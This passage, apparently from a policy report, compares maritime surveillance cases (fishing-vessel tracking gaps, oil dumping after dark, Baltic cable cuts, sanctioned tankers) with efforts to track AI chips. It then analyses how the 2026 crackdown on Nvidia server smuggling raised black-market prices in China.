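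Many governments also require fishing boats to carry a vessel monitoring system, a sealed device that reports the boat's position by satellite to the fisheries authority, typically every hour or two. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) explains that crews are not allowed to switch it off and competitors cannot receive its signal. Governments rarely share the data, so Argentina's coastguard may have no information about a Chinese boat whose position the Chinese authorities know.

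Satellite radar works without the crew's cooperation. The satellite sends radar pulses to the sea surface and records the reflections, even at night and through cloud. A metal hull shows up as a bright spot. Analysts use AIS tracks to work out where each broadcasting ship was at that moment and rule out the spots that match. The remaining spots are probably ships that were not broadcasting. Radar misses many small boats, and it records ships only while the satellite is passing over. The next pass may be days later.

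| | AIS | Vessel monitoring system | Satellite radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the ship | Anyone | Mainly the government where the ship is registered | Anyone with the images |
| Can the crew prevent it? | Yes, with a switch | Only by breaking the law | No |
| Does it identify the ship? | Yes, if the crew is honest | Yes | No |

### Ships that fall silent

Welch and colleagues searched 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent from 2017 to 2019 for gaps that looked deliberate. They used a set of rules to distinguish switched-off transponders from poor reception, and excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of a coast. They found more than 55,000 suspected switch-offs, about 50 a day, and over 40 per cent of the vessels had at least one. These gaps hid 3.2 to 6 per cent of the vessels' time at sea, depending on how much of the longest gaps one counts.

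The locations of the switch-offs suggest that some crews had something to hide. Switch-offs were common where refrigerated cargo ships waited to take on catches at sea, and just outside the 200-mile zones in which countries control fishing. Over 96 per cent of the switch-offs near these boundaries were next to a foreign country's zone. The *Oyang 77* stopped broadcasting nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coastguard caught it fishing illegally inside. In another case, a crew turned off the ship's transponder but forgot a second one on its fishing gear, which kept broadcasting while the ship met a refrigerated cargo vessel.

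But many silences have harmless explanations. Near Alaska, American trawlers often turned off AIS while their compulsory monitoring devices continued to report to the US authorities. Welch and colleagues think these crews were hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Tuna boats also went silent in waters with many pirates. Treating every silent boat as a poacher would waste most of a coastguard's patrols, but silence can still be a useful warning sign, as it was with the *Oyang 77*.

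The study also cannot count boats that never carried AIS. Earlier research cited by Welch and colleagues estimates that boats with AIS do only 50 to 80 per cent of the fishing more than 100 nautical miles from shore. The hidden 6 per cent is therefore a share of the activity of boats that normally agree to broadcast their positions. Nvidia's tracking software similarly covers only the customers who install it.

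### Two counts of fishing in protected waters

In July 2025, *Science* published two papers that used radar to look for boats in marine protected areas and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) looked only at areas where industrial fishing is banned. They found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when the satellite passed over, about a ninth of the density in the unprotected waters of coastal countries.

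Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, studied coastal protected areas, many of which allow industrial fishing. They detected industrial fishing in 47 per cent of these areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67 per cent of the vessels they detected did not appear in public tracking data. In areas in the strictest management category, that share was 80 per cent.

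The two results are compatible. An area counts towards the 47 per cent whether it has one boat or a hundred, while Raynor and colleagues measured how many boats there were. The 80 per cent is a share of detections, so it can be high even where there are few boats. For example, a strict reserve with five detected boats, four of them untracked, has a higher untracked share than an open one with 60 untracked boats out of 100.

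If one vessel were always present in every 20,000 square kilometres, it would spend 8,760 hours a year there, or 0.44 hours per square kilometre. Seguin and colleagues estimate an average of 4 hours of fishing per square kilometre per year in their areas, about nine times as much. This comparison is rough, because a boat that radar detects may not be fishing. Still, Raynor gives a similar factor of eight in an article for National Fisherman, comparing detections in the other paper's areas with those in areas that ban industrial fishing.

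Neither paper shows that surveillance kept the boats out. Governments find it easiest to ban fishing where few people fish. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* calls this "opportunistic placement", which helps countries meet international targets for protected waters. Raynor writes that the data do not show whether boats stayed out because of good enforcement or a convenient location. Seguin and colleagues found that the size and remoteness of an area mattered more than its management category. Depleted fish stocks could also keep boats away, since skippers have little reason to burn fuel where there are few fish.

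To measure a ban's effect, researchers would have to compare the same waters before and after it began, and compare them with similar waters that stayed open. This would measure the combined effect of the rule and its enforcement. To isolate the effect of surveillance, they would need a place where surveillance starts or stops while the rule and the fish stocks stay the same.

### When the patrol ship is away

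The Dutch part of the North Sea comes close to meeting these conditions. Trawlers there are banned from using nets with very small holes, because such nets also catch young fish that have not yet bred. One Dutch inspection vessel patrols for illegal nets, but it is absent for about 19 full weeks a year because of holidays, maintenance and duties abroad.

*Unseen annihilation* (Kastoryano and Vollaard, 2023) compares the sole that boats sold at auction in weeks with and without the patrol from 2017 to 2019. Illegal nets can be detected in the auction records because they catch a larger share of small sole. That share was higher in weeks without the patrol than in neighbouring weeks. Kastoryano and Vollaard estimate that about 14 per cent of the fishing vessels switched to illegal nets when the inspectors were away.

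This is good evidence that the patrol deterred some crews, since the rule did not change and the fish stocks could hardly have changed within a week. The patrol evidently did not deter crews who used illegal nets every week. It also had an advantage over tracking alone, because a boat's position does not show what kind of net it is using, just as a chip's location does not show who is renting it.

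### Oil discharged after dark

Ships produce oily waste that they should treat or leave in port, but some crews save money by pumping it into the sea. Oil smooths the waves, so a slick shows up on radar as a dark patch. The Dutch coastguard has used a radar-equipped aircraft to look for slicks by day and night since the 1990s.

Radar was about as likely to detect an oil slick at night as during the day, but a detection at night was very unlikely to lead to a conviction. Algae and fresh water can also cause dark patches on radar images, so Dutch prosecutors needed an observer on board to confirm by eye that a patch was oil, which was impossible after sunset.

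Ben Vollaard, an economist at Tilburg University, used this difference to test whether crews were avoiding punishment. If crews were waiting for darkness, discharges would rise in the afternoon in December and late in the evening in June, rather than at the same hour all year, as they would if crews cleaned their tanks after dinner. *Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (2017) found that discharges rose suddenly after sunset throughout the year, based on flights from 1992 to 2011.

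According to a minister's answer in the Dutch parliament's *Vragen van de leden Van Gerven en Kooiman* (2013), an earlier report on the research estimated that ships discharged twice as much oil at night as by day. If nights last 12 hours on average and crews would otherwise have spread their discharges evenly over 24 hours, half the oil would have been discharged at night instead of two-thirds, so about a sixth of all the oil had moved from day to night. The shift was small in litres, however. In a working version of the study, *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2015), Vollaard found displacement only after 1999, when discharges had already fallen considerably.

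The 2017 paper concludes that even a tiny chance of capture and a mild punishment can have a major effect on behaviour. The daytime risk was small. The aircraft was in the air only about 15 per cent of the time, and the coastguard could link a slick to a ship in only about one case in ten, which gives a 1.5 per cent chance of identification, before any trial. But waiting a few hours for sunset is easy for a crew, so a very small risk is enough to change when it pumps out the waste. Persuading the crew to pay for disposal in port would probably take a larger risk.

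Dutch flights recorded about 75 per cent fewer slicks by 2013 than in 1992. The minister credited stricter rules, surveillance, enforcement and more environmentally aware crews. In *Twenty years of Belgian North Sea aerial surveillance*, Lagring, Degraer and colleagues (2012) found that slicks became rarer after each of two rule changes, the stricter status that the North Sea received in 1999 and a European law on waste facilities in ports. Comparing earlier and later years cannot exclude other causes, but the port law plausibly contributed, because a cheap legal way to get rid of waste reduces what a crew gains by dumping it.

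Crews may also have switched from discharging oil to discharging other substances. The Royal Belgian Institute of Natural Sciences reports that oil slicks seen on its flights have become rare over the past decade, while discharges of other harmful liquids have risen slightly. Some of those discharges are legal, so the increase is weak evidence of evasion.

Satellites can now find slicks far beyond the range of a coastguard plane, but identifying the ship remains difficult because someone must match the slick with a ship that was there hours earlier. From July 2020 to the end of 2021, the environmental group SkyTruth and its partners found more than 1,500 possible illegal discharges around the world, according to gCaptain. They could use tracking data to identify the ship in about 180 cases, or 12 per cent.

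### Cables in the Baltic

Undersea cables carry almost all data between continents, and some carry electricity. A ship that drags its anchor can cut one by accident or on purpose. After several cuts in the Baltic Sea, NATO launched Operation Baltic Sentry on 14 January 2025, with frigates, patrol aircraft and sea drones. The table lists the main cases from October 2023 to the end of 2025 in which authorities suspected a particular ship.

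| Date | Ship | Damage | What happened to the ship or crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Newnew Polar Bear* | A gas pipeline and data cables | It sailed on, and Hong Kong later charged the captain |
| November 2024 | *Yi Peng 3* | Two data cables | It waited at anchor for a month, then left |
| December 2024 | *Eagle S* | A power cable and four data cables | Finland seized the ship and charged three officers |
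| 26 January 2025 | *Vezhen* | One data cable | Sweden seized it, decided the damage was an accident and let it go |
| 31 December 2025 | *Fitburg* | One data cable | Finland seized the ship |

Damage to undersea cables has been easier to detect than to punish. A cable operator notices a break at once, and AIS shows which ships were above the cable. Finnish authorities boarded the *Eagle S* within a day. But in October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case against the ship's officers, finding that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside its territorial waters. The prosecutors appealed. Other captains might conclude that authorities will probably identify their ships but may not be able to punish them.

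About 11 months passed between the *Vezhen* and *Fitburg* cases without a comparable cut, although Sweden investigated slight damage to a cable in February. NATO officials took this as a sign that the patrols were working, but a short calculation shows that it is weak evidence.

If cuts happen independently at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of none in t months is e^(−λt). There were three cases in the 15 months before Baltic Sentry, or 0.2 a month. At that rate, the chance of 11 months without a cut is e^(−2.2), or about 11 per cent, even if the patrols had no effect. However, the 15 months begin with a cut, which makes the rate look higher than it was. Counting from January 2022 instead gives three cases in about 36 months, which raises the chance to about 40 per cent.

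The patrols may still have helped. The chance of 11 quiet months would have been 33 per cent if the patrols had halved the higher rate, and 11 per cent if they had done nothing. This should modestly raise confidence in them. But the quiet period excludes the case that occurred 12 days after the operation began. Baltic Sentry's first year had two cases, compared with 2.4 expected at the earlier rate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

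If cables are cut once a year on average, a government would need about three years without a cut before the chance of so long a quiet period arising by luck fell below 5 per cent. It also has to know what the patrols are meant to prevent. They might discourage sabotage, but they do less to stop a careless crew that hasn't noticed its anchor dragging, unless someone watching the ship's track calls to warn the crew.

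### Sanctioned tankers and false positions

Companies that carry sanctioned oil use what the press calls a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. These tankers often switch off AIS or broadcast false positions. In late 2025, the tanker *Skipper* broadcast a position off Guyana while satellite images showed it loading oil in Venezuela.

Analysts can expose a false position by checking a photograph of the place where the ship claims to be. Some satellites can also estimate where a radio signal came from by measuring the signal, without relying on the position given in the message. Timing a chip's reply to check its location uses the same principle, because a sender can fake the contents of a message more easily than the physical properties of its transmission.

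Exposure alone did not stop the trade in Iranian, Russian and Venezuelan oil. Commercial firms and volunteers tracked it for years and published the names of many tankers, but the fleet kept growing. The owners had already accepted being seen, and the buyers did not mind.

Sanctioning ships did more because it affected their business partners. In January 2025, the United States sanctioned about 180 ships, most of them tankers carrying Russian oil. Banks, insurers and ports that dealt with these ships risked losing access to the American financial system. A large Chinese port operator in Shandong told its ports to turn sanctioned tankers away, and Indian refiners became reluctant to accept them. Many of the ships sat idle for months. The European Union and Britain also sanctioned hundreds of tankers, but this generally had less effect on buyers in Asia, who feared American penalties more.

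Russia's total seaborne exports of crude oil changed much less, because other tankers took over the cargoes and some listed tankers returned to work. Replacing ships and persuading buyers to take the risk cost money, so listing tankers probably reduced Russia's profit per barrel. It is hard to say by how much, because when the discount on Russian oil widened sharply in late 2025, the United States had also just sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies.

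The effect of boarding a ship depended heavily on what authorities did next. In September 2025, French forces boarded the *Boracay*, a tanker linked to Russia, and prosecutors charged its captain, but the ship sailed on within days at little cost to its owner. In January 2026, France stopped another tanker, the *Grinch*, and held it for several weeks until the owner paid a fine.

On 10 December 2025, the United States seized the tanker *Skipper* and the roughly 1.8 million barrels of oil on board. Six days later, President Trump announced a blockade of sanctioned tankers sailing to and from Venezuela. Several tankers turned around, and Venezuela's oil exports fell by roughly half that month. This was the largest short-term effect of the three methods, but a cyberattack on the state oil company also disrupted loading. Later figures can't be used to separate the blockade's effect from the cyberattack's,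 because American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026 and Washington then took control of the country's oil sales.

| Method | Effect on the ships | Effect on the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking alone | More false positions and switched-off signals | Little visible effect |
| American listing of named tankers | Many stood idle, and some later returned | Higher costs, but similar volumes of Russian oil |
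| Boarding and quick release | A delay of days | Probably little |
| Seizure of ship and cargo | Total loss for the owner, and other ships turned back | A sharp fall in Venezuelan exports, with other causes at work |

Smugglers also adapted to the boardings. While American ships were chasing the tanker *Bella 1*, its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and the ship joined Russia's register under a new name. American forces seized it anyway in January 2026, but a Russian flag can still protect a tanker from a government that does not want a confrontation with Russia. When Estonia tried to stop a tanker bound for Russia in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace, and the tanker continued to a Russian port.

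### A second sensor for chips and a rule for silence

A chip's owner can disconnect it, just as a fishing crew can switch off its AIS transponder, so the authorities need a second source of information that the owner does not control.

Satellites cannot detect chips inside a building, but an electricity company's meter could provide a similar check on a whole site. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre stop responding, and the operator blames a firewall. If eight chips and their server draw 10 kilowatts, the site normally uses about 2.5 megawatts, of which the unresponsive chips account for about 0.6. The firewall is a plausible explanation if consumption has not fallen, but a drop of a quarter should prompt an inspection that week. A smuggler could keep consumption up with older chips or electric heaters, but these would add to the cost of the diversion and an inspector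 could find them.

BIS would also need access to both sources, or it would be as poorly informed as Argentina's coastguard.

European fishing law shows how regulators can respond to missing tracking data without first proving a crime. If a boat's compulsory tracking device fails, the skipper must report the boat's position by other means at least every four hours. Once back in port, the boat generally may not leave again until the device works. Honest skippers lose some time, but nobody can keep using a broken transmitter as an excuse for missing data.

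BIS could write a similar condition into export licences. An owner whose chips stopped responding would receive no more chips from Nvidia or its partners until it had explained why and shown the existing ones to an inspector. The authorities would not have to prove diversion in court, where the Dutch radar evidence failed.

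## What the 2026 crackdown did to the Chinese black market

The United States tightened enforcement against chip smugglers at the end of 2025 and charged three people linked to Super Micro in March 2026. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened investigations, and by November Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian companies it allows to buy its chips. Over the same period, banned chips became much more expensive in China. The price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 22 million a year later.

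That rise alone does not show that the measures worked. The published figures are mostly asking prices from a few anonymous dealers, and demand for AI chips was also growing.

### What dealers asked for a B300 server

In April 2026, four people in the industry told Reuters that the price had risen from about 4 million yuan to 7 million (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). Two of them put the American price at about $550,000, up from $500,000 in late 2025. Around the middle of the year, the *Financial Times* reported a price above 8 million yuan based on interviews with "multiple" Chinese traders, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

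The steepest rise in B300 server prices came later. *倒卖B300* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports quotes in Shenzhen of more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October. Three resellers then told the *South China Morning Post* that the price had held at around 22 million for several weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

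| Date | Price in China | US price quoted with it | Source of the Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | Four people in the industry (Reuters) |
| April 2026 | 7m yuan ($1m) | $550,000 | The same four |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8m yuan ($1.1m) | $400,000 | "Multiple" traders (*Financial Times*) |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17m yuan ($2.5m) | $550,000 | Dealers in Shenzhen (Caijing) |
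| Late November 2026 | About 22m yuan ($3m) | $770,000 to $1.2m | Three resellers (*South China Morning Post*) |

Other reporters heard similar prices. The Insider's *WP* reports that stallholders in Shenzhen quoted The Washington Post prices of $3 million to $3.4 million in November, and that one said the price had been $2 million two months earlier. The rise in prices is therefore fairly certain.

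The American prices agree less well. The *Financial Times* figure of $400,000 is for the DGX B300, the version Nvidia sells under its own name, while Reuters gives a price for B300 servers in general. By November the *Financial Times* put the price outside China at about $600,000. Differences in configuration and rising memory costs could explain part of the spread.

An asking price also doesn't mean that anyone bought at that price. Caijing followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August and heard that the owners of some B300 servers were staying at a hotel there. He found 40 or 50 people waiting at the hotel, all of them middlemen, and two months later he still hadn't closed a deal. When so many brokers pass on the same offer, counting advertisements greatly overstates the number of servers, and each broker may add a margin that no buyer pays.

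### How much risk the price would cover

If smugglers face no penalty and their only cost is the server, they break even when they lose a share of their servers equal to 1 − C/V, where C is the purchase price and V the price in China. At the American price quoted at the time, they could have lost about 12 per cent of their servers in late 2025, 45 per cent in April and 64 per cent in mid-2026 and still broken even. The sources disagree about C, so the last two columns below hold it constant.

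| Date | US price quoted at the time | US price of $400,000 | US price of $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 12% | 30% | 4% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Mid-2026 | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| 10 October 2026 | 78% | 84% | 78% |
| Late November 2026 | 60–74% | 87% | 82% |

Most of the apparent jump from 45 to 64 per cent comes from the *Financial Times* using a lower American price. If either American price is used for both figures, the increase between April and mid-2026 was only four or five percentage points. The increase over the whole year is large with either price.

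Smugglers were evidently willing to trade at the late-2025 price, so if they paid about $500,000 per server, they must have expected to lose fewer than one in eight. Their margins had also been shrinking. *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (The Japan Times, 2023) reported that two Shenzhen vendors asked $20,000 for an A100 chip in June 2023, twice the usual price. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES reported a markup of 50 per cent on servers with eight B200s. By the end of that year, the markup on a B300 server was about 14 per cent. These are different products, but the falling markups suggest that the trade had become routine.

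The larger gap in 2026 may be payment for risk. If sellers think they are more likely to lose a server or go to prison, they will want more money for each server that gets through. If so, enforcement had deterred everyone who would not take the risk at the old price.

But the gap also rewards anyone who stays in the business and can still find servers. If a smuggler who bought at $550,000 and sold at $3 million thought the chance of capture was 10 per cent, the penalty would have to feel like a loss of about $21 million per server to cancel the profit. Few people can have expected a penalty that large, and it is no easier to believe that sellers instead expected to lose four servers in five. Most of the gap in November was therefore probably a windfall for the people who had stock, plus margins for the brokers between them and the buyer.

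The Taiwanese smuggling case is better evidence of what smugglers themselves earn. Prosecutors allege that the group that sent 74 B300 servers to China made a profit of about $21 million, according to World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*. That is about $284,000 per server. If the group paid $550,000 for each server, it could lose about 34 per cent of them and still break even. At the same cost, the mid-2026 price in China implies a break-even loss rate of 50 per cent.

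If the group had also paid for the 56 servers that customs officers stopped, and never gets them back, it lost about $31 million on them, turning the alleged profit into a loss of about $10 million. A single seizure can ruin a scheme even when the price in China is twice the price in America. That is less likely at November's prices, when the profit on one server that got through could pay for four that didn't.

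### Other reasons for the rise

Demand surged, which could have raised prices substantially even without enforcement. Pan and colleagues cite Morgan Stanley's finding that the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported up to six or seven times as much use of their models in February and March as in December.

Demand alone, though, should have led dealers to sell more servers as well as charge more. In 2025 they could apparently meet strong demand. One distributor said "There's no shortage", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, aggregoctt's repost of *Financial Times* reporting. In late 2026, a Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock. They had become harder to bring in, and Reuters' sources said prices rose sharply after the smuggling crackdown put the grey market under pressure.

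Beijing also told customs officers to block the H200 at the border after Washington approved its sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Chinese companies could not lawfully import the H200 in late 2025 either, so the block only took away a supply they were expecting. Buyers who had been waiting for H200s probably turned to smugglers, which would help explain the price rise early in the year. The block is less likely to explain why the price nearly doubled again between the middle of the year and September, because it was already in force.

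Higher prices worldwide explain little of the early increase in the Chinese price. By April, it had risen by 75 per cent, while the American price had risen by about 10 per cent. World prices may explain more of the later increase, because a shortage of memory chips was raising the cost of AI hardware everywhere and some American listings exceeded $1 million by November. But the Chinese price rose more than fivefold over the year, so even a doubling of the American price would account for only part of the increase.

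Prices inside and outside China moved in opposite directions after 16 November, when the United States announced its restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers outside China began offering thousands of B300s intended for data centres with Chinese customers. An index of American rental prices fell from $7.72 per chip-hour in late October to $7.19 in late November, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent over the second half of November, according to 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

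A worldwide shortage cannot explain that divergence. But the divergence is mainly evidence about the rental rule, and most of the increase in server prices came earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a *Financial Times* report that a B300 system had already sold for $2.8 million in China in October. The rule has also left surplus servers in Southeast Asia, which smugglers might buy cheaply and sell in China for several times the price.

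Gaming cards are a weaker comparison. Nvidia's RTX 5090 fell from more than 60,000 yuan to about 50,000 by mid-November, while B300 servers stayed near their peak. According to Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal*, traders attributed the fall to earlier stockpiling, weak retail demand and a false rumour about Nvidia's production plans. Still, the fall shows that no general panic raised the price of everything Nvidia makes.

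### How many servers still arrive

Nobody has published a count of the B300 servers that reached China in 2026, and we cannot estimate it from the price without knowing how much buyers spent. The price rose to 5.5 times its earlier level. If Chinese buyers' total spending on smuggled B300 servers had stayed the same, for example, they would have got 82 per cent fewer servers. If they had doubled their spending because AI had become more profitable, they would have got 64 per cent fewer. If they had spent 5.5 times as much, the crackdown would not have reduced the number at all.

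Rental prices give some reason to doubt that many servers sell for 22 million yuan. In April, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, so 37 months' rent would have covered the purchase price of 7 million. Covering 22 million at that rent would take almost ten years, longer than the server is likely to be useful. Rents have risen since, but they would need to have tripled to make buying as attractive as it was in April. Some companies that fear losing access altogether may still pay 22 million, but probably not many.

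One of the Shenzhen stallholders seemed to agree, telling *The Washington Post* that prices rise when Washington or Nvidia restricts supply, but that beyond a certain point demand is very low, which is bad for his business. The resellers who spoke to the *South China Morning Post* described delivery times of several weeks or more.

Other dealers claimed to have plenty of servers. On 12 October, a Chinese reseller called Runli offered 80 B300 servers that it said were in Malaysia and could be shipped through Hong Kong to Russia or elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. WireScreen, which found the offer, could not confirm that any of Runli's past shipments contained restricted Nvidia chips. Videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also advertise B300 servers, but many of the sellers may be middlemen or scammers, according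 to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

The number of smuggled servers has probably fallen, since dealers who would profit from selling more report that they have none, but nobody knows by how much. Repeating earlier searches of Chinese documents would help researchers estimate the drop. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers found that buyers were getting H200s through the grey market before any lawful sales, according to LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*. Researchers could now count how many new tenders specify B300s, and how many of those the buyers cancel or change to another chip. Some buyers will have become more secretive, so researchers should also check whether tenders for lawful hardware have become vaguer.

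### What Chinese companies use instead

Many companies rented chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's shorter list of approved buyers encouraged Chinese groups to lease chips abroad instead of smuggling them or finding other sources, so it displaced demand rather than deterring it. The November rule has since restricted leasing abroad too. A *Financial Times* survey found that rents inside China, once lower than American ones because smuggled chips were so plentiful, had matched or exceeded them by mid-2026.

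Others bought older machines. The price of a server with eight A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026. An A100 has roughly a third of the arithmetic power of an H100, and a B300 has about 3.4 times as much as an H100 on the measure BIS uses. Per unit of computing power, an A100 server therefore cost about half as much as a B300 server in late 2025 and about four-fifths as much by mid-2026, even though the A100 uses far more electricity for the same work.

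Chinese companies also modify gaming cards to run AI models, and bought more than 1 million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a banned workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of the year. For 2027, Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of a weaker card that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make. Most of the compliant cards suit simpler work, such as processing a user's question before the model starts to answer. They help a company serve its customers, but are a poor substitute for B300s when training a large model.

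Huawei is the main domestic alternative. It expects to produce 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, and the *Financial Times* puts China's total supply at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. Huawei's software is also less developed than Nvidia's, so switching takes time. Even so, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, as 方 reports, citing Reuters.

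The crackdown is only one cause of that. Thubron notes in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that Beijing had already been pushing companies away from Nvidia, and Semafor reported in April that some large companies were competing for Huawei's chips because a new AI model had performed well on them. But Huawei's servers are easier to sell when smuggled Nvidia servers cost five times as much.

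### Arrests, inspections or cautious suppliers

Inspections alone seem to have had little effect on the market. Inspectors visited Megaspeed and Super Micro's suspicious customer between June and December 2025, yet the markup on smuggled servers was at its lowest at the end of that year. The inspections may have helped indirectly, if they produced evidence for the later arrests.

The evidence that the arrests raised prices is stronger. Reuters' sources linked the scarcity to the March prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder, and the price had nearly doubled by the end of April. Demand and uncertainty over H200s were also raising the price at the time, so the prosecution can't account for the whole increase. It may also have frightened smugglers less than the companies that supply them, since every server maker learned from the indictment what its own staff could be charged with.

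Suppliers' caution probably had the largest effect over the year as a whole. There were always enough willing dealers. Caijing describes former restaurant owners, gold traders and beauty-salon owners who were trying to enter the business but could not get servers. This evidence says less about exporters, because Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so brokers in Shenzhen risk much less than the exporters who ship them from Malaysia or Taiwan. Fear could have reduced the number of exporters even as the number of brokers grew. Still, a higher price can tempt a frightened exporter to return, whereas an exporter who has lost access to a supplier cannot ship anything at any price.

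Suppliers became even more cautious in November. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and some sellers refused to supply cloud companies that rent even one chip to a Chinese customer, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. A trader told the *New York Post* that only the chips already shipped or on their way remained, and that they would last two or three months. He also predicted a price of $4.5 million, though as a seller he benefits if buyers believe him.

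Enforcement and supplier caution together very likely raised the price of smuggled servers, and it is somewhat likely that supplier caution mattered more than fear of arrest. If Nvidia resumes deliveries to the four countries while prosecutors keep up the pressure, and the price in Shenzhen then falls sharply, that would mean access to suppliers was the main constraint. If the price stays high even though servers are again plentiful in Malaysia and demand has not grown, smugglers are probably afraid of being caught.
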